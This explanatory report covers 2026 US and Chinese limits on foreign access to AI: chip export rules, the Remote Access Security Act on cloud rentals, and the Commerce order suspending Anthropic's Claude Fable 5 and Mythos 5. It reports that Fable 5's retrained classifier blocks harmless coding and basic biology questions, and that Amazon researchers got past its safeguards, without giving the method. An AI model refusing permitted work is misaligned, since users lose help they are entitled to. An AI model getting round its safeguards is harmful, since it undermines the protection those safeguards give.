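# The "silicon curtain": Chinese and American restrictions on foreign access to AI in 2026

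## The phrase "silicon curtain" and what each country can withhold

Journalists use the term "silicon curtain" for the barriers that the United States and China are putting up around their artificial intelligence (AI) technology. Companies in the two countries build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, known as frontier models. In 2026 each government took up measures to keep foreigners from accessing some of these models, and the US government also worked on rules for who may use the chips that run them.

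The news site Semafor applied the phrase to these measures on 9 July 2026, in a short item based on a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering limits on global access to the country's top models. Semafor added that Beijing's plan echoes American efforts to restrict frontier AI and that both countries want to wall off their most advanced technology. A day earlier, Hsiao (2026) had written in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that a shift toward such limits would mirror recent moves in Washington.

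Both claims go somewhat beyond the news they are based on. Reuters had reported only talks in Beijing, whereas Washington had already issued an order in June that cut foreigners off from two models made by the American company Anthropic, though only briefly, as The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) noted. The Chinese talks also covered open-weight models (Semafor called them open-source), which anyone may download. Restricting models that companies give away is different from interrupting sales of an expensive service, as Washington did. Semafor noted that Chinese restrictions would make the many American businesses that depend on cheap Chinese AI pay more, but would also damage Beijing's pitch to poorer countries that Chinese models are an affordable development tool.

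### Where the phrase comes from

The oldest documented use of the phrase is in the title of Hayes's *Behind the silicon curtain* (1989), a book about life and work in Silicon Valley that has nothing to do with trade. A Publishers Weekly review, also titled *Behind the Silicon Curtain*, called the book a polemic and cited its figures on drug use and divorce.

By February 2021 the phrase had come to refer to a split between the United States and China. Boehm (2021), in *A Silicon Curtain Descends*, used it for the first Trump administration's campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Much of that campaign was about chips. According to the article in Reason, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 under American pressure, and the Commerce Department then targeted Huawei's other suppliers. Fischer (2023), in *Silicon Curtain*, a chapter from the Swiss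 university ETH Zurich, also focused on hardware, using the phrase for Washington's effort to get its allies, above all the Netherlands and Japan, to match its controls on chip-making machines. Fischer compares this with CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, and doubts that the old method will work as well now. By one estimate American companies and agencies produced about 70 per cent of the world's cutting-edge technology in the 1970s, a share they no longer have.

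In 2024 the phrase took on broader meanings. In a text reported by CleanTechnica (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari used it for a division between digital networks running on different code, which separates Russia from the European Union as well as China from the United States. An opinion piece from UTS (2024), an Australian university, used it for a Cold War-style divide in technology generally. Anatoly Motkin, president of the organisation StrategEast, has used it for the dependence of countries that let China build their digital infrastructure, so in his usage the curtain comes from what China supplies rather than what it withholds. By October 2026, *A Silicon Curtain Is Descending Across the Semiconductor World* (Cytera, 2026) had applied the phrase to chips again, but described the pattern as "not a clean decoupling" because trade in older kinds of chip continues.

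Chinese officials prefer the phrase "iron curtain". At the end of September 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, urged the United States not to draw one around AI, according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of a "technological iron curtain" made of export controls, according to *Beijing Warns US Chip Curbs Are Building a 'Technological Iron Curtain'* (Faisal, 2026). Both officials describe a curtain built by the United States alone, whereas Semafor describes one built by both countries.

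The phrase "silicon curtain" can refer to chips, networks or models, depending on the writer. In July 2026, Wang (2026), in *China eyes AI model curbs as tech rivalry moves beyond chips*, suggested that the focus of the rivalry might be moving from chips to models. That would affect more than which goods are restricted, because a supplier can take back some parts of AI after handing them over but not others.

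### Chips, rented computing power, weights and API access

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips, the best known of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. A buyer with the chips in its own building can train any model on them, for any purpose, until they wear out. The seller can refuse further orders but has little control over chips it has already delivered. Nvidia has written software that can show which country some of its newest chips are operating in. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the American think tank IST, points out that Nvidia stresses it cannot use the software to switch a chip off.

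Even without a kill switch, chips already sold become less useful for frontier training over time, so a halt to chip sales does harm gradually. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that the computing power used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. If that pace holds, a stock of chips just large enough for a frontier run today will supply roughly a quarter of the computing power needed for an equally long run next year, and about an eighteenth the year after.

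Companies can use chips without owning them, though. Cloud providers rent out time on theirs, so a customer in Shanghai can train a model in a data centre in another country without importing anything. This is known as remote access. The customer gets most of what an owner gets, but access is less certain. Tang and Tran observe that cloud providers already meter use for billing and can, in principle, revoke access in real time. By then, the customer may have finished training the model and copied the resulting file home. The provider also has to know whom it is serving, and customers linked to China have reportedly rented through intermediaries to hide who they are.

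Renting computing power and buying chips are partial substitutes. Tang and Tran expect that freer chip sales would reduce Chinese demand for American cloud services, since owned hardware can be cheaper and is less vulnerable to policy changes. Tighter cloud rules would push some customers towards buying or smuggling chips. According to Faisal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled.

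Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, remove its safeguards and pass on copies, all without the developer's knowledge. No one can recall the file once it has been downloaded, so a government that bans a release after that point can in practice block only the next version. The file is of rather little use, however, to a country without chips. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, has 671 billion weights, which fill 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least five of them just to load the model.

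The remaining way to supply AI is through an API (application programming interface). The user sends a request over the internet, the provider's servers run the model, and the answer comes back. The user never receives the model's weights, and the provider can change the terms of use or, within minutes, close an account. But a rival can keep the answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, lists smuggled chips, chips rented outside China, and answers collected for distillation as the three American inputs that kept Chinese developers close to the frontier. He also describes moves by Washington and the American labs against all three in November 2026.

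The two governments can therefore withhold very different things. American companies sell API access and cloud time, which they can cut off immediately, and chips, which they can refuse to replace. Chinese companies have mostly given away model weights, and they can't take back copies that people have downloaded. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that policy can separate hardware supply chains but that the software layer is too porous for a clean break. This is true of downloaded weights but fits API access less well, because a provider can shut off a model on its own servers faster than any customs service can stop a chip.

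### Where things stood before the summer of 2026

American controls began with hardware. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, barred sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 5,000, just above the rule's threshold of 4,800. According to Fischer, the Biden administration wanted the largest lead over China it could get, whereas earlier administrations had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead.

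By McGuire's figures, the controls held Huawei back. In late 2025 the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and Huawei's output for the year came to about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. McGuire argues for keeping the controls, but the 5 per cent figure probably overstates Huawei's output, because it assumes that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate.

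The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week in office in January 2025, would have reached much further, covering the whole world. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access to American chips, most other countries would have had quotas, and China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have had almost no access. The rule also put the first American export controls on model weights, which applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but not to open-weight models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it and planned to rescind it. The formal repeal came much later, but in practice American policy had returned to controlling hardware.

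Then the hardware controls loosened as well. On 8 December 2025 the administration said it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and on 13 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could sell there before. Tang and Tran set out the conditions:

- Sales must not materially delay American orders, and total shipments to China may not exceed half of those to American users.
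- Buyers must identify who will use the chips, including remotely.
- The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, which lets Washington collect a 25 per cent tariff.

Some researchers estimate the resulting limit at just under a million chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026.

Chinese regulators reportedly approved H200 imports selectively and in some cases tied them to purchases of domestic chips. McGuire had interpreted China's earlier refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Tang and Tran see a long-standing effort to limit dependence on American suppliers, with the H200 as a stopgap until domestic production grows. The conditions on H200 imports favour Tang and Tran's interpretation, because Beijing was still restricting the better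 chips after they became available.

The contrast was reversed for models. DeepSeek released R1's weights for anyone to download, and other Chinese developers also released the weights of their best models. American companies have published weights too, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers, and by July 2026 even Meta, long the main American advocate of open weights, had a premium model to sell. The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI* (2026) attributed part of China's quick progress to openness and reported that new models from the Chinese start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot AI rivalled American ones. The chip shortage may be one reason Chinese developers release weights, since a developer that can't serve users worldwide from its own machines can still let them download the model. When McGuire wrote, there was no sign of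 any large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran.

Washington has meanwhile begun to press other governments to choose. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, reported a leaked State Department letter on the subject, which has its place among the main measures of the year:

- **January 2026:** The US House of Representatives passes the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to rented chips.
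- **13 January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case licensing of H200 sales to China.
- **June 2026:** Washington cuts foreigners off from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- **July 2026:** Reuters reports that Beijing is discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models.
- **August 2026:** The State Department's letter leaks, warning 35 partner countries against joining both American and Chinese AI initiatives.
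- **October 2026:** China publishes a draft of its export catalogue, the list of technologies that exporters may not sell abroad or may sell only with a licence.
- **November 2026:** The United States issues a rule on advanced chips in overseas data centres.

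## The US bill on renting chips through the cloud

The Remote Access Security Act concerns chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Tencent, which makes the messaging app WeChat, is not allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H200. In December 2025 Barron's reported that Tencent had secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited the deal in a letter urging senators to pass the bill. The signatories acknowledged that Tencent had not broken any export rule, because it did not own the chips.

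### How the gap works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president control the export of items from the United States, their re-export between foreign countries, and their transfer within a foreign country. BIS uses these powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which require a licence to ship a Blackwell chip to Shanghai.

If a company in Malaysia lawfully buys the same chips and rents them to a customer in Shanghai, the customer can train a model on them and download the weights. The chips never leave Malaysia, so the customer has not caused anyone to export, re-export or transfer one. Freshfields, in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), says this gap led to the growth of businesses in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that rent chips to customers who could not import them.

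BIS had given cloud providers grounds for thinking this was allowed, in three advisory opinions that predate the chip controls by eight years or more. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises them in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026):

- **2009:** When a customer uses rented computing power to produce controlled data and then exports it, "the provider of the computational capacity would not be the 'exporter'".
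- **2011:** A cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data on its network. (A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States.)
- **2014:** Letting customers use software online is not an export of the software, as long as they do not download it.

Latham & Watkins caution that each opinion answered a narrow question, mostly about the provider's duties rather than the customer's. BIS could also already act against some dangerous uses. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it warned in 2025 that giving customers access to advanced chips to train AI models could require a licence if the model might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China. But it had no general power to require a licence from a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model.

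It is uncertain how much computing power Chinese companies obtain through this gap. The think tank IAPS's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* draws on reports that they could rent the equivalent of 670,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would increase China's access to advanced computing power by about 60 per cent in 2026. That implies China would have access to roughly 1.1 million H100 equivalents without the rentals. A Blackwell chip has a little over twice the processing power of an H100, so Tencent's 15,000 Blackwell chips would make up about 5 per cent of the rented total. If the estimate is roughly right, there are many more such deals.

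### What the bill would change

The House version of the *Remote Access Security Act*, H.R. 2683, defines remote access in ECRA and adds the term alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers in much of the statute. A foreign person has remote access when they use an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location. The definition applies only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It covers negligent access, but the bill does not lower the level of intent that prosecutors must prove for a crime.

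BIS could then require a licence for remote access, just as it does for a shipment, and ECRA's existing penalties would apply. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil fine is $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so a violation involving a $500 million cloud contract could bring a fine of $1 billion. BIS could also forbid an offender from using controlled items remotely or providing access to them.

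The bill would not restrict anyone until BIS issued regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a licence and how it would judge applications. BIS would have to keep two congressional committees informed of its plans but would not need their approval.

Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in April 2025 after the Senate had let an earlier version lapse. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a page that tracks the bill, 39 members did not vote, and the House used a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. Senators Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton, both Republicans, and Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, both Democrats, had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. Both bills went to the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs.

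### The House and Senate texts

The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) has the same name and purpose, but would give BIS much less power.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
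| Service | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure only |
| Finding on risk | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The House and Senate texts require different findings on risk, and the difference may matter more than it seems. Under the House text, the Secretary could act on what a customer might do with a rented cluster. The Senate text requires a risk that someone's use of the item has already demonstrated. Its examples include training a model that makes biological weapons easier to build, evades human control, or finds and exploits software flaws automatically. On a strict reading, BIS would have to wait for evidence before acting, even if the training run was already under way.

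The Senate's shorter list of users also makes intermediaries more useful for evasion. The list covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but the licence requirement works only if the provider or BIS can tell when a Malaysian customer, for example, is a front for a Chinese user. The House text would let BIS require licences for all foreign customers of a large cluster.

IAPS's main criticism of the Senate text is that it covers only infrastructure as a service, one of three kinds of cloud service defined by the US standards agency NIST. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processors and storage and installs its own software. With platform as a service, the provider also manages the machines and supplies the tools, and the customer brings its code and data. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program. Under the Senate text, a Chinese company that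 needed a licence to rent bare chips could train the same model on a managed platform without one. IAPS recommends adding platforms, including any managed service for training or running AI models, while still limiting the bill to items on the Commerce Control List.

That seems a sensible fix, since the United States wants to control the training run, whoever manages the machines. IAPS is less sure about the House text, which appears to cover software as a service too. API access to a model counts as software as a service, so a law about renting chips could also give BIS clear authority over API access. IAPS does not think this is reason enough to leave software out. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had already restricted two Anthropic models by letter, using rules that IAPS considers poorly suited to the purpose. A statute could at least set out what BIS may and may not do.

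### The Cloud Security Act

On 26 June 2026 Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, announced a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act. Federal law generally prohibits cloud companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, so a provider that suspects a customer of working for a foreign adversary takes a legal risk if it tells the government. The bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026).

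Moolenaar and Gottheimer, the bill's sponsors, describe it differently. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar said it "will require" companies to protect their products by verifying who their users are. The official title of the *Cloud Security Act* fits Gottheimer's account better because it refers to "exceptions for notifications" to the government, which suggests permission rather than a duty.

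On its own, the bill would give BIS more information but little new power. If a provider reported that a Chinese company was renting 10,000 Blackwell chips, the rental would be legal unless the use fell under the 2025 warning. The reports would be much more useful if the Remote Access Security Act also passed.

### The case for the bill and the objections

Supporters mainly argue that if Washington can stop a company from buying a chip, it should also be able to stop that company from renting it. Sen. Dave McCormick's office, in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could require a licence. McCormick also said that BIS currently has "no authority to require a license", which is too strong in light of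 the 2025 warning. Americans for Responsible Innovation says more carefully in its letter that ECRA does not explicitly authorise such controls.

The letter, whose signatories include McGuire, also makes a military argument, citing, among other evidence, a Georgetown University study of thousands of AI-related Chinese military contracts. Close to three-quarters of the suppliers in the study were civilian companies with no state ownership. This is good evidence that civilian and military AI in China are closely linked, but it doesn't show that the Chinese military has used a model trained on rented American chips. The commercial argument needs less proof. A Tencent executive has called the shortage of chips and computing power the company's most severe problem in developing AI, and renting relieves that shortage.

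Law firms that advise cloud and data-centre companies have described how the bill could burden their clients, and one concern is its breadth. Latham & Watkins note that the House text would let BIS control remote access to far more than AI chips, and IAPS warns that a badly drafted law could give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software services. Supporters reply, correctly, that the bill creates no new controls by itself. The objection, though, is about what BIS could do later, and a sponsor's stated intention to target AI computing would not bind a future Secretary of Commerce. The Senate's limits on items and users address the objection better, and IAPS's amendment would keep both.

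The companies would also have to check their customers. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* points out that cloud firms have built their compliance systems over nearly twenty years on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export. Latham & Watkins advise them to start screening customers, consider checking where users connect from, and plan for customers losing access while a licence application is pending. Verifying identity is much harder when a customer hides behind an intermediary than when it uses its own name, though Moolenaar, in supporting the Cloud Security Act, has argued that it is simple. BIS could reduce the burden by requiring licences only for large clusters of advanced chips, since a handful is not enough to train a frontier model. The Remote Access Security Act would allow such a rule but does not require it.

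Another worry is that customers will move to providers outside the United States. The senators evidently took this seriously, because their bill would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress how any planned rules would affect the competitiveness of American cloud companies. The best reply is that the EAR cover American items wherever they are, as well as some foreign-made products of American technology. Baker McKenzie expects that BIS could pursue foreign companies that broke the new rules. A customer that left Amazon for a Malaysian provider with Nvidia chips would therefore gain no legal advantage. To avoid the rules, it would need a provider with chips outside US jurisdiction, and Huawei makes too few to replace Nvidia's soon. Some business might still move, because BIS would find it harder to inspect a data centre in Malaysia than one in Virginia.

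### From the Senate committee to the defence bill

By the summer of 2026 supporters were looking for another route through the Senate. Congress has passed the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often use it to pass measures that might stall on their own. On 17 June FDD Action (2026), an advocacy organisation, publicised a coalition letter asking Congress to include the Remote Access Security Act in the defence bill and to make cloud providers verify their customers. At the end of June Lawler offered the House text as an amendment to the bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

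In mid-July, senators planned to add three other bills to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office. They were the AI Overwatch Act (on sales of advanced chips), the Chip Security Act (on tracking chips after export) and the MATCH Act (on chip-making machines). The Remote Access Security Act was still waiting in the Senate at the end of July, though Freshfields gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law.

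The Senate had still not passed the cloud bill in early December, but the AI Overwatch Act had incorporated its main idea. Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the three chip bills to the defence package. This was the last approval the plan needed before the package went to a vote. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal reported that it now also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, in language McCormick backed. BIS had issued its own regulation in November, which Dille (2026) described in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

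In July, according to a summary from Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026), the AI Overwatch Act only required the Commerce Department to certify, before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, that the sales would not facilitate remote access by unauthorised parties. Such a condition applies only to new sales, so it would not cover chips already running in data centres abroad. If McCormick's new language instead follows his own bill, BIS could require licences for those chips as well, but training on a managed platform and API access to American models would still not be covered.

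## The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while the cloud bill was pending in the Senate, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department was acting as though it already had the power to control API access. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department dropped the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

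### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. In April Anthropic had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair security flaws in their software. By early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through this invitation-only programme, Project Glasswing, according to Fortune (2026). On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and stop the model from answering them, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

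At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses these letters to tell an individual company that it now needs a licence for a given export. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), notes that BIS had used the same tool to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

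The licence requirement covered sending the models abroad, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), on the trade site Cyber Security News. Foreign persons are people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated elsewhere. Some of Anthropic's own staff were foreign persons, and the company would have had to apply for individual licences to give any of them access. It risked civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply.

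Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government was forcing the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The company's other models stayed online, and some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

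Sorting users by nationality would have been hard even with more time. Many companies had built Fable 5 into their own software, so when a foreign employee used it, Anthropic would have seen only a request from an American customer. Greenberg Traurig warned these companies that an internal tool or an automated agent could pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model without anyone noticing.

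### The reported bypass and Anthropic's answer

In the letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no details. The immediate cause of the order was that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

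An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass could turn the model into a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety.

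Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws. It also said the government had given it only verbal evidence. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. If that is right, the order did not deny Chinese intelligence services any of the help described in Amazon's report, because they could have got it from a Chinese model.

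The government could still worry about bypasses that nobody had found yet, though that risk had existed since the launch. Only safeguards keep ordinary Fable 5 users from the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, and Anthropic concedes that no model's safeguards can probably be made perfect. The Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later examined both the original and the improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

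Outside experts mostly sided with the company. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

Some observers suspected that the government issued the order out of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to control rival models with comparable abilities. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, alarm at Amazon's finding explains the order better than a plan to punish the company, though the bad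 relations probably contributed.

### Exemption and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. More than 100 American companies and institutions were on it, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026).

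The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Commerce had in effect decided to trust chosen users rather than safeguards. A French engineer at an American company on the list could use Mythos 5 again, while an American with an ordinary Claude subscription could use neither model.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models and all users. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, gives the commitments that Anthropic made in return:

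- It will look for security risks and deal with them before others exploit them.
- It will work with the government on procedures for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It will report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

Anthropic described its side of the bargain more fully. It promised government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to work with the testers and a large allocation of computing power for government research. For Fable 5, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned to users around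 the world on 1 July. Within days, some were complaining about blocked questions on basic biology and tighter limits on coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Commerce may have gained more by withdrawing the order than by issuing it, because the licence requirement covered two models, while the commitments extend to Anthropic's future models.

### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is part of the EAR and lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of ECRA and allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

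Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government's authority was plausible on its face, but he had not seen the letter. Bloomberg published it the next day, and lawyers who read it were more sceptical. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, raises many of the same doubts.

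A model may not count as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit export law best, but API customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected only foreign employees with access to the file. Lutnick named the models themselves, and Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated a model as controlled technology. He did not identify any other item for which the models are necessary, so it is hard to see how they meet the definition.

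Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might count as technology instead. If the EAR cover a piece of hacking software, an answer explaining how to use it might be information necessary for its use. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter was about the models, not particular answers. The theory would also justify much less than Lutnick ordered. It could support blocking dangerous answers, as Fable 5's classifiers are meant to do, but not stopping someone in Toronto from using the model to translate a letter.

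BIS normally controls an item by giving it a number on a published list. The only number for model weights came from the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. The letter of 12 June bound one company and set no threshold. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead use a holding category, 0Y521, and publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know which models were covered.

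### Whether answering a prompt is a release

Even if a court accepted that Fable 5 is controlled technology, Commerce would still have to show that Anthropic exported it. Giving foreigners inside the United States access to Fable 5 would be a "deemed export" only if it involved the "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology is not one either. Fable 5's users see only its answers, so Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release. BIS's three old opinions on cloud services also favour Anthropic.

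Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the House's passage of the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that current law does not cover remote use. This is reasonable evidence but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

The best argument for Commerce's position is that a rival with access to a model can use distillation to copy much of what it can do, even without obtaining the weights. On this view, giving access amounts to releasing the technology. Anthropic itself has often complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek use distillation in this way.

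An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the chance of distillation should not make answering a prompt a release, by analogy with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to source code through a slow and difficult process.

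The analogy is persuasive, and it understates Anthropic's case in one respect, because a person with object code has the program, while a Fable 5 user has only some answers. Commerce could reply that distillation is a real possibility, since Anthropic says that rivals are already doing it. Distillation takes huge numbers of questions, though, so it might justify cutting off customers who behave like a rival laboratory, but it is a poor reason to cut off a foreign student who asks ten questions a day.

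The object-code rule does not settle the matter for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an ordinary export. For those users, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic sent the model itself abroad. Reddie points out that normally only access to such models' capabilities crosses the border. It seems even harder to describe that access as sending the model abroad than as a release.

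The EAR also exempt software that is already widely available, and Anthropic could plausibly have used this exemption for its models, according to Harvard Law Review. The exemption would make it harder for Commerce to justify controlling Fable 5. If answering prompts releases the model, Anthropic had arguably released it to the whole world on 9 June, and the exemption might apply. If answering prompts does not release the model, there was no deemed export to control. The exemption would be less likely to cover Mythos 5, which only a few partners had received.

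### The worldwide ban and the Legion lawsuit

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or occupation. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

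Commerce could defend the breadth of the ban by citing the risk of diversion, which section 744.22 also covers. The officer in Beijing might open an account through a company in Oslo, and Anthropic had admitted that it could not check nationality in real time. This argument has some force for anonymous customers but almost none for Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company can identify. Lutnick exempted them after two weeks.

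The ECRA provision, section 4817(b)(1), is a better basis for a worldwide ban because it has no list of countries. But it also applies to exports of technology, so Commerce would still have to show that the model is technology and that giving access to it is an export.

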